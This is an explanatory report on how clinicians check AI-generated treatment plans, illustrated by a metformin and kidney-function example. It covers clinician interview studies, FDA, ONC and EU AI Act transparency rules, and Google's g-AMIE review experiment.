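# Explanations and confidence displays for AI-generated treatment plans

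## AI-generated treatment plans and what it takes to check one

An AI-generated treatment plan is a set of actions that software proposes for one patient, such as drugs, doses, tests, referrals and follow-up, with their timing. In most uses, a clinician (a doctor, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist) reads the plan and approves, changes or rejects it before treatment starts. Developers often put other material next to the plan, such as a summary of the patient's record, a list of reasons, or a percentage for how likely the system is to be right. This material, called a display, is meant to let the clinician catch a bad plan without redoing all the work.

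### Four kinds of plan

Some treatment plans are little more than a number. People with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin need a new dose whenever their blood glucose shifts. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested iNCDSS, software that calculates these doses. It used patient data from the hospital's computers to produce insulin doses for the next 24 hours, which physicians reviewed on their morning rounds. The trial randomised 149 inpatients at three hospitals in China to five days of doses set by either the software or senior endocrinologists. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the software and 73.6% with the endocrinologists, which met the trial's criterion for the software being no worse. Physicians adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations. Researchers have built dosing systems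 for other conditions, including one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford, ranks antidepressants for an individual patient. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes its algorithm, which combines several prediction models built on trial data and health records, then adds the preferences of patient and clinician, mainly about side effects. The patient and clinician go through the ranked list together and choose a drug. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports a trial with more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK, in which people who used the tool were around 40% less likely to stop their antidepressant in the first eight weeks than people in usual care. The trial was not double-blind and much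 of its outcome data is missing, so the true benefit could be smaller.

A radiotherapy plan is much bigger. It consists of a three-dimensional map of radiation dose and the beam settings that will deliver it. At the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands, a neural network predicts the dose at each point in the body for patients with throat cancer, and an optimiser turns the prediction into a plan that the proton machine can deliver. Van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, followed 78 such patients over 28 months. A planner spent about two hours adjusting each plan, using a separate tool that estimates how low the dose to healthy organs could go. A radiation oncologist, a planner and a physicist then reviewed the adjusted plans slice by slice and accepted all 78. The adjustments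 raised the share of plans that met the coverage goal for the lymph node areas from 78.2% to 88.5%.

The least structured kind of plan is a care plan written in prose. Given a patient's history, a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can write out drugs, tests, referrals and follow-up in one document. Researchers have tested GPT-4 in a randomised trial of physicians' management decisions. Unlike the insulin software, which can only get a dose wrong, a written care plan can have an error in any sentence and can also omit something that nobody thought to look for.

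Use of these tools in late 2026 is uneven. Groningen routinely plans radiotherapy this way, but the review *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026) concluded that problems with data quality, generalisability, interpretability and safety still limit wide adoption. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise* (June 2026) announced results from ARCHERY, a study of more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. The software planned radiotherapy to a high standard in over 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. These figures measure the quality of the plans, not patients' health, because the hospitals did not treat anyone with the AI tool, according to the study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry.

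Language models have entered treatment planning less formally. In an American Medical Association survey cited in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 30% of the physicians who use AI used it to create treatment plans. It is unclear how many of those plans reached a patient, or how much they were edited first. In oncology, many of the tools now in use do not deal directly with patients but transcribe visits and take in medical records, according to the cancer physician Johnetta Blakely in *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026).

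### Why a plan is harder to check than a diagnosis

A diagnosis classifies a patient's condition, and a later test can often show whether the classification was right. Treatment decisions draw on what researchers call management reasoning. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the thinking by which clinicians combine clinical information, preferences, medical knowledge and circumstances to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up and the use of limited resources. The paper notes that such decisions have no single best solution. A clinician checking an AI-generated plan therefore has no correct answer to compare it with, and a plan that differs from the one they would have chosen may still be good.

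Preferences are a large part of the reason. In an essay republished by NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia who studies management reasoning, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. In a study of more than 82,000 men with early disease, fewer than 3 in 100 died of it within 15 years whether they were treated or monitored, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who were monitored. One of Parsons's patients is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he opts for treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat to his life, so monitoring suits him better. A system that recommended surgery to both would be wrong about one of them, and the biopsies would not show which one.

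Even after treatment, the right answer may stay unknown, because a patient goes through only one course of treatment. Radiotherapy teams can partly address this by making a second plan by hand for comparison, but van Bruggen and colleagues point out that routine use of AI planning removes the manual plan that studies rely on. Planners in their department made a full manual plan for every fifth patient, 16 in all, and compared it with the AI plan. Comparisons outside real care can also mislead. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes an experiment in which reviewers preferred machine-made radiotherapy plans to human ones in 72% of head-to-head comparisons. When the plans were for patients about to receive treatment, physicians' choice of the machine-made ones fell by 21%.

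Checking a plan also means checking its timing, because the items depend on each other and a list of individually sensible actions can still be a bad plan. For example, a plan might reasonably include both metformin, a widely used tablet for type 2 diabetes, and a scan that uses iodinated contrast dye, but the two are safe together only if they are timed correctly. Doctors judge whether a patient can take metformin by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Under the US prescribing label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026), a patient with an eGFR between 30 and 60 has to stop the drug at or before the scan, and can restart only if a kidney test 48 hours later shows stable function.

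### An example: metformin and an old kidney result

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes, and her blood glucose is too high on diet alone. An AI system reads her clinic's record and proposes starting metformin at 500 mg twice a day with meals, raising the dose by 500 mg a week as she tolerates it, and checking her blood glucose again in three months. The plan relies on an eGFR of 52 from eight months ago and does not mention a newer result of 28 from a laboratory outside the clinic.

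The kidney thresholds in the A-S Medication Solutions label are these:

| eGFR | Patient not yet on metformin | Patient already taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Do not start (contraindicated) | Stop |
| 30 to 45 | Starting not recommended | Weigh benefit against risk of continuing |
| Above 45 | Kidney function no bar to starting | Continue, with a kidney test at least once a year |

They come from a decision by the US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), which replaced an older limit based on a single blood measurement, creatinine, and allowed some patients with moderately reduced kidney function to take metformin. The lower limit is there because of the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that has killed some patients. The kidneys clear metformin, so the drug accumulates when they fail.

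The plan is ordinary at an eGFR of 52, but the label rules it out at 28. It looks fine on its face because the dose matches the label's starting dose and a result of 52 supports it. A simple automatic rule might not help either. The label calls for an eGFR before the first dose but sets no maximum age for the result, and patients already on the drug need a test only once a year (more often if they are elderly). A rule that accepted any result from the past twelve months would let this plan through.

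### The steps of checking

Medical schools teach prescribing as a sequence of steps. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* (Hartjes, Richir and colleagues, 2024) describes the World Health Organization's six-step approach, which starts with the diagnosis, moves on to choosing a therapy and talking with the patient, and ends with evaluating how the therapy worked. Checking an existing plan requires somewhat different questions.

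1. Are the facts right? The clinician compares the data behind the plan with the record, including the dates. The 52 is a genuine result and the system copied it correctly. It is also eight months old.
2. Is anything missing? Here it is the 28. It could as easily be heavy drinking, liver disease or a contrast scan next week, all of which bear on metformin. This question is the hardest to answer from the plan alone, because the text of a plan gives no sign of what its author left out.
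3. Does each action follow from the facts? Starting metformin follows from 52, and the dose follows from the label.
4. Is it safe for this patient? With an eGFR of 28 it is not, however good the drug is for type 2 diabetes in general.
5. What would change it? A current eGFR below 45 would argue against starting, and one below 30 would forbid it. Since a single low result can come from a passing illness, the clinician might repeat the test before giving up on metformin for good. The patient's own wishes could change the plan too.

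A clinician who checked only the reasoning (question 3) would approve this plan, even though it has an error under question 2. A display that lists the system's reasons mostly helps the clinician answer question 3, so it may not reveal this error.

### Explanation, confidence and reliance

An explanation shows why the system recommends something. It can be a feature attribution, which lists the patient data that most influenced the output, such as an eGFR of 52, high blood glucose and no current diabetes drug. It can also be a written rationale, usually from a language model, such as "metformin is suitable because kidney function is adequate". Either could accurately describe how the system reached the plan and still mislead the clinician, because the system did not use the eGFR of 28.

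A confidence score is a number or label, such as 92%, for how likely the system is to be right. The score is well calibrated if the system is right in about 92 of every 100 cases that get 92%. Even a score that is well calibrated over many patients can still accompany a serious mistake about one of them. Calibration is also harder to measure for treatment plans, because someone must first define "right", and several plans may qualify.

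Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, which here means starting the metformin. Under-reliance is the opposite error. If the 52 were from last week and there were no newer result, a clinician who rejected the plan out of general distrust of AI would deny the patient a suitable drug. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. But a clinician could also search the record carefully, fail to find the outside result, and approve the plan.

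Hartjes and colleagues describe how prescribers normally guard against their own mistakes. A first choice comes to mind automatically, from memory of similar patients. Good prescribers then check it quickly, and if something seems off (a "red warning light", as one pharmacology professor put it), they switch to slower analysis. With an AI-generated plan, the system provides a complete first choice, and the clinician has to question a plan they didn't come up with.

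Questioning a treatment plan takes effort. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, and the working memory used for deliberate reasoning has limited capacity, as Cook and colleagues note. To catch the error in the metformin plan, someone has to open a second set of results, compare dates and recall the thresholds while keeping the rest of the plan in mind. A display can reduce that work, or add to it by giving them more to read.

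Cook and colleagues studied ten videos of simulated consultations and could not confidently tell deliberate thinking from automatic thinking by watching. The pace of a conversation may not show whether the choices behind it were careful or habitual. Adoption rates have the same problem. The physicians in the insulin trial may have accepted 99% of the recommended doses because the doses were good, which the glucose results suggest, or because they had stopped checking. To tell which, a researcher needs cases in which the system is wrong.

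### Who answers for the decision

In October 2026 Parsons and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School published a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that clinicians must keep responsibility for treatment decisions. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length. They grant that AI already matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that guidelines and trials fit many patients badly because of other illnesses, social circumstances or different goals. In their view, departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and somebody has to answer for doing so. They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

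This argument does not depend on AI being inaccurate, so improving the models would not refute it. However, Parsons and Rodman hold that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out. Signing an unread plan would not count. Whether clinicians who review many AI-generated plans a day keep reasoning about each one is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on what they see and how long it takes to read.

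In survey figures that EMARKETER reports, 99% of the practising doctors surveyed said physicians should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. The same article describes health experts who argue that AI could deliver better care than doctors, whether or not those doctors use AI. If they are right, Parsons and Rodman's case would still hold as a claim about accountability, but it would be harder to defend as a way of getting the best outcome for the patient.

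*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) raises a different objection, that making the clinician the safeguard shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and does not reliably protect patients. In its example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious, but the endocrinologist judges it a harmless cyst. Accepting the flag could mean needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means extra documentation and, if the tool is right, a delayed cancer diagnosis and legal liability. The clinician in the metformin case is in a similar position, but without a flag as a warning. Whoever signs that plan is responsible for the missed result of 28, whether or not the software gave them a fair chance of finding it.

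## What clinicians ask to see and what regulators require

Clinicians have good reason to want certain information with a treatment plan they must answer for. Researchers have interviewed clinicians about what they want to see, and regulators in the US and the EU have written their own lists, which only partly match what clinicians want. The interviews described here concern software that predicts or diagnoses, so they are indirect evidence about treatment plans.

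### Interviews with intensive care staff

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. Half had more than 20 years' experience and three had less than ten. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a mock-up of software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The mock-up showed a feature attribution with three factors next to each alert.

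The researchers used two methods to produce the attributions and chose cases in which the prediction was right but the methods disagreed. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm topped one list and was missing from the other. The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider the wider picture, and three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

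That tolerance may not carry over to treatment plans. A nurse who doubts an alert can check the patient at the bedside, but looking at the woman in the metformin example would not reveal that her eGFR had fallen to 28. The scenarios also included no wrong predictions, so the study doesn't show whether a plausible explanation would have led anyone to make a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most in complex cases, for junior staff, and while clinicians are first learning to trust a tool, and that they matter less as users gain experience. The support is uneven. Six participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or decision is. Only two mentioned the clinician's experience, and the supporting quote came from a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues.

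That the need for explanations fades with time is an inference. Eleven participants said that repeated exposure and consistent performance would shape their trust, but none reported experience with an AI-driven tool, and the study did not follow anyone over months of use. The prediction is plausible but not entirely reassuring, because a clinician who stops reading the reasons once the tool has usually been right is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

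Twelve participants also said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. In the metformin case, that tendency would work against the patient, because a clinician who had seen only the result of 52 would agree that "kidney function is adequate."

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni et al., 2019) surveyed clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments. They wanted to see which patient data had led to a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *Hello AI* (Cai et al., 2019), which studied diagnosis, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Before relying on the system, the pathologists wanted to know about it as a whole: its strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had built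 it to do well, and whether it tended to grade more harshly or mildly than they would.

### The patient, the tool and the next step

The requests in these studies fall into three groups: facts about the patient, facts about the tool, and advice on what to do next.

The intensive care staff most often wanted facts about the patient. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing or blood pressure, rather than routine figures like length of stay. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses. For the metformin plan, the equivalent would be a list of every eGFR result in date order. This would show the problem if the outside laboratory's result had reached the system.

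Most requests about the tool were for proof that it works. Nine participants mentioned evidence or clinical usefulness, and one doctor would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in a hospital like their own. Two participants wanted respected colleagues to endorse it. Six wanted to know how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased.

Fewer participants wanted advice on the next step. Three wanted the software to identify the likely cause, for example by naming sepsis instead of just flagging a fast heart rate, and there was some interest in suggestions of specific tests to order. One senior doctor would trust the software to list which patients to see first, but not to advise on "what dose of drug to use and what drugs to use on people". This is only one doctor's opinion, but it suggests that a clinician who welcomes an alert may not want a treatment plan.

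Seven also asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional, and five asked for clear graphics with little text.

It is hard to say how far these wishes vary by specialty. The pathologists put more weight on the tool's general character and the intensive care staff on the individual patient, but the two groups were using different software for different tasks. Only staff in children's units asked for the software to take account of parents' concerns. Rahman and colleagues suggest that junior clinicians may use explanations partly to learn, while senior ones look at them mainly when the output surprises them. This is a hypothesis, since the study had only three junior participants. Interviews also record only what clinicians expect to find useful, which can differ from what changes their decisions.

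### The FDA and independent review

In the US, software that supports medical decisions counts as a medical device, subject to FDA oversight, unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. To meet the criteria, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional without directing their judgement. Under Criterion 4, it must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

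These criteria apply differently to the kinds of treatment plan described earlier. Radiotherapy planning software works from scans, so it is a device. A tool that gives a doctor a ranked list of drugs based on the patient's record can avoid device status if it meets Criterion 4. Some insulin software can too, but not if it analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because the FDA treats those readings as a signal.

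A full treatment plan is harder to classify as decision support, because the FDA considers software that produces one specific treatment output, instead of a set of options, to be doing more than supporting a decision. The agency softened its position in January 2026 and will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). One of the FDA's examples is a program that drafts a treatment plan, including possible drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. A clinician should then review, revise and finalise the plan. If the same program also analysed brain scans, the FDA would regulate it.

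Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes "more than minor" and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment. The agency issued the revision on 6 January and replaced it with the current version on 29 January.

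The change is significant for treatment plans because a drafted plan is usually one recommendation. But the FDA limits the leniency to cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. Several plans are often defensible for the same patient, so it is unclear how many drafted plans would qualify.

To satisfy Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
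- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including whose data it learned from and how it did in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data

Only the last item has to be in the software's output. The others can go in the labelling, which a clinician may never open. The whole list is also nonbinding, so a developer can satisfy the law in another way. A tool that goes through device regulation instead does not need to meet Criterion 4.

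Two of the guidance's worked examples bear on the metformin plan. In one, software lists treatment options for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected data were missing from the record. That check would not have helped here, because the system had an eGFR and lacked only the newer one. In the other, software for a chronic lung disease shows the date of the measurement it used. A date beside the eGFR of 52 would at least have shown the clinician that the result was eight months old.

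The FDA says software for urgent decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The deterioration alerts that Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive care staff would therefore probably count as devices in the US. The FDA's examples of software it will continue to oversee include a close parallel, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

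### The US rule on source attributes

A separate US rule covers tools that come with electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies records software, and health care providers must use certified software to take part in one of Medicare's payment programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. The law firm Hooper Lundy groups them into nine categories, which include who funded the tool, its intended patients and uses, uses to avoid, the data behind it, steps taken to ensure fairness, outside validation, measured performance, and plans for maintenance and updates. People often call this set of facts a model card.

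All of these describe the tool rather than the patient on the screen, and they did not have to appear beside a recommendation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists three permitted ways to provide them: direct display, drilling down through menus, or a link to another page. The text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required the software to give access to "a limited set of identified users".

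The requirement is about to end. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing it as part of a wider cut to certification rules, known as HTI-5. The American Hospital Association asked for the decision-support rules to stay as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the California Department of Justice (2026) called the removal a step backwards for accountability and transparency. ONC scaled back many other parts of the plan, dropping 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes every source attribute requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward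 Course* (2026).

ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), it is unclear whether the rule would add any transparency requirements.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs treatment decisions.

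Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it, such as a hospital, can interpret its output. They must also supply instructions that cover its purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Neither article prescribes what a clinician should see next to a recommendation, so two products with very different displays could both comply.

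Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare. The list does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose doctor follows an AI-generated treatment plan would usually have no claim under Article 86.

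The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted applied them to these products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Where the lists differ

The table compares what the intensive care staff in the study by Rahman and colleagues asked for with what each set of rules covers.

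| Information | Staff who raised it | FDA, Criterion 4 | US source attributes (to 28 December 2026) | EU AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's trends | 10 of 14 | Relevant patient facts; trends not specified | No | No |
| Evidence that the tool works | 9 of 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty of this output | 6 of 14 | Not specified | Overall performance only | Overall accuracy only |
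| Deeper analysis of the likely cause | 3 of 14 | No | No | No |
| Missing or faulty patient data | Not listed | Yes | No | No |
| Who funded the tool | Not listed | No | Yes | No |

What clinicians ask for and what regulators require overlap most on evidence that the tool works. Regulators focus on facts that are the same for every patient, which a developer can document once and an inspector can check, while clinicians mostly want information that changes with each patient. The FDA comes closest to covering what clinicians want, but only in a nonbinding recommendation.

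For example, a published accuracy of 90% satisfies a requirement to disclose performance, but the clinician wants to know whether the AI is likely to be wrong about this patient.

The participants' main requests, however, do not include the FDA's flag for missing data, perhaps partly because people rarely think to ask about missing information. If so, a developer who built only what clinicians requested in interviews could leave out one of the more useful displays.

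### Whether anyone reads the disclosures

ONC's main argument for dropping the source attributes was that clinicians did not use them. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* traces this to developers, who reported that most clinical users did not engage with them. The developers were paying to comply, so they had a financial interest in reporting low use, but their claim is easy to believe. A clinician in the middle of a shift has little reason to open a document about training data, and half of the staff Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be short and optional.

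Supporters of disclosure reply that bedside clinicians were the wrong readers to count. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the attributes were mainly for institutional readers, such as the officers who buy a hospital's software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a hospital's AI committee could ask for the model card before a tool went live and later compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises.

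A hospital might also care who pays for a tool. The essay describes a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain care in advance, and the companies involved earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed them. These were payment decisions, not treatment plans, and the payment terms may not have caused the denials. Even so, a hospital choosing software would want to know about such an incentive, and a clinician reading one recommendation would be unlikely to ask.

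However, the institutional defence is incomplete, because ONC originally said that the attributes would also have value for individual users, as Hooper Lundy's summary records. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" So it is fair to count low use by clinicians as a partial failure. But the rule allowed developers to put the information behind a link, so low use is weak evidence of whether clinicians would read it in a more convenient place.

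The objection is therefore a strong argument against long disclosures beside each recommendation, but a much weaker one against having the document at all. Without the rule, a hospital that wants the information will have to negotiate for it in its contract. Hospitals and clinicians told ONC that this shifts the work of vetting AI onto them, and a small hospital will probably have less bargaining power than a large one. The FDA's guidance suggests a way to serve both readers, which is to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available.

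## Structured summaries linked to the patient record

A summary of the patient's case with links to the full record shows the most relevant facts first and lets a clinician look up the rest. It mainly helps the clinician check whether the facts behind a treatment plan are right. Electronic health record vendors have started to build AI-written summaries into their products, so many clinicians may see this kind of display before any other.

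### How software makes a summary

A language model picks out facts such as symptoms, current drugs and test results from either the patient's record or a transcript of a conversation, and writes them under fixed headings. Some systems also link each statement to the passage it came from. Fixed headings let a reader go straight to the drug list, for example, and make some gaps easier to notice because an empty heading stands out.

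g-AMIE, a research version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, writes its notes in stages, which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The system first interviews the patient by text chat. It then writes up the patient's history and any measurements, using a template that requires an entry under every heading, even if only "N/A". Next, the model receives this write-up along with the transcript and produces a diagnosis and plan. Last comes a message to the patient in plain language, with no template.

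The researchers chose this order so that the plan would follow from the organised facts, but an early mistake can affect the later steps. In one case g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

### The SOAP note

g-AMIE's headings are those of the SOAP note, a format that the physician Lawrence Weed devised to make medical records more systematic. The letters stand for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The metformin plan would look like this as a SOAP note with source links:

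| Section | What it contains | Metformin case | Source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | What the patient reports: symptoms, history, current drugs, allergies | Type 2 diabetes, managed by diet; no diabetes drugs | Last visit note |
| Objective | Measurements, examination findings and test results | Blood glucose above target; eGFR 52 (eight months ago) | Clinic laboratory results |
| Assessment | The diagnosis, or a list of possible ones, with the reasoning | Diabetes not controlled by diet; kidney function adequate for metformin | None (a conclusion) |
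| Plan | Tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up | Metformin 500 mg twice a day with meals, rising by 500 mg a week as tolerated; recheck glucose in three months | Prescribing label, for the dose |

Every link here works, and the only sign of the error is the date beside the eGFR, which appears only if the template includes dates.

### The g-AMIE experiment

Vedadi and colleagues wanted to know whether a doctor could safely approve g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans after the patient had left the chat. They first interviewed 10 outpatient physicians, whose experience ranged from 6 to more than 30 years, and asked each to sketch a screen for this review. All 10 preferred the SOAP format and wanted to be able to edit the note and consult the original conversation.

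Google calls the resulting screen the clinician cockpit. It shows the patient's main complaint across the top, the transcript on the left, the four SOAP sections in the middle, and the draft message to the patient on the right. The reviewer can edit the note and the draft, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested it with 60 scripted cases, using actors as patients. Half the cases involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under UK guidance, and half did not. Each actor played the same case three times by text chat: with g-AMIE, with a primary care doctor early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were 20 doctors, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. They all had to follow g-AMIE's main rule, which was to collect the history without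 giving the patient a diagnosis or personal medical advice. They then wrote a SOAP note and a draft message.

Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes on the new screen. They did not know who had written each note, though some may have guessed because g-AMIE's were much longer. Finally, 19 independent doctors rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
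|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted the patient message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan | 50% | 60% | 58.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Share of expected next steps that the plan included | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |

An AI grader produced the last two rows by checking against the answers written for each case. The bottom row matters most for treatment plans. g-AMIE usually had the right diagnosis, but its plans contained well under half of the steps the case writers expected. The human groups did no better. The independent doctors also often found missing tests and treatments, and found inappropriate ones less often, so the main weakness of these plans was omissions.

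### What the reviewers changed

Reviewers edited the plan for clinically significant reasons more often than any other section. They commonly added important tests or moved the patient to a higher level of care. When editing g-AMIE's notes, they also shortened the text a lot and often deleted the justification for the diagnosis.

That justification was an explanation in the sense used here, and physicians removed it to save space. They may still have found it useful, since a reviewer can read and accept the reasons, then decide that nobody else needs them in the record. The removal suggests that text written to help the reviewer should be separate from text meant for the permanent record.

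Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than notes written by people, probably because g-AMIE's were longer. Reviewing them still took about 40% less time than a full consultation. The consultation times come from an earlier study in which doctors also worked by text chat, so the time saved over an ordinary visit is unknown.

The edits did not reliably help. They made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of 60 cases (21.7%) and better in only four. Edits to the human-written notes improved the diagnosis more often, in 20% of the early-career doctors' cases and 16.7% of the other group's. Edits to g-AMIE's management plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up better. The independent doctors judged that reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, even though reviewers had accepted nearly all of the messages.

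Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. One is regression towards the mean, since g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and a change had more room to make them worse. Reviewers had no training in the task and could not contact the patient directly from the screen. They also did not know which clinic or hospital they were meant to be working in, and may have pictured a different one from the raters. Some useful edits, such as removing an invented detail or adding a safety warning, may not have affected the ratings.

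These explanations are reasonable, and some of them would make the edits look worse than they were. Still, the result is a concern for any scheme that relies on clinician review to make AI-generated plans safer. The reviewers were experienced and could see the full conversation, and the researchers had told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

### Length and effort

g-AMIE can write a long note at almost no cost, whereas busy clinicians learn to be brief. The extra length is not pure waste. Raters preferred g-AMIE's notes for completeness, accuracy and readability overall, and the system had asked about more of the warning symptoms on the case writers' checklists than either human group, so it had more to report. The researchers found no significant correlation between a note's length and its ratings, but they could not rule out that length made notes seem more complete.

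g-AMIE's notes were weakest in the objective section, which it often left empty even though some actors had measurements such as temperature or blood pressure to report. Both human groups did better there. In a real clinic this section would hold the eGFR, so gaps in it are a concern. A system connected to laboratory results might fill it more reliably than one that has only a chat.

In interviews after the experiment, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because a single note had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. They also complained that the subjective section often came as one large paragraph, and asked for bullet points. The evidence on effort is limited, because the researchers did not measure cognitive load with a standard instrument during the reviews. Instead, the seven filled in a modified version of NASA-TLX, a workload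 questionnaire, from memory. The researchers suspect that g-AMIE's longer notes increased the load, but they did not test this.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all of its authors. In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn that the results do not mean g-AMIE is better than clinicians, because the workflow suited the AI and was new to the clinicians. The study also used actors instead of patients, and its 60 constructed cases do not represent a normal clinic. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced, so its error rates are probably out of date, but there is less reason to think that reviewers would now behave differently.

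### Summaries in a working clinic

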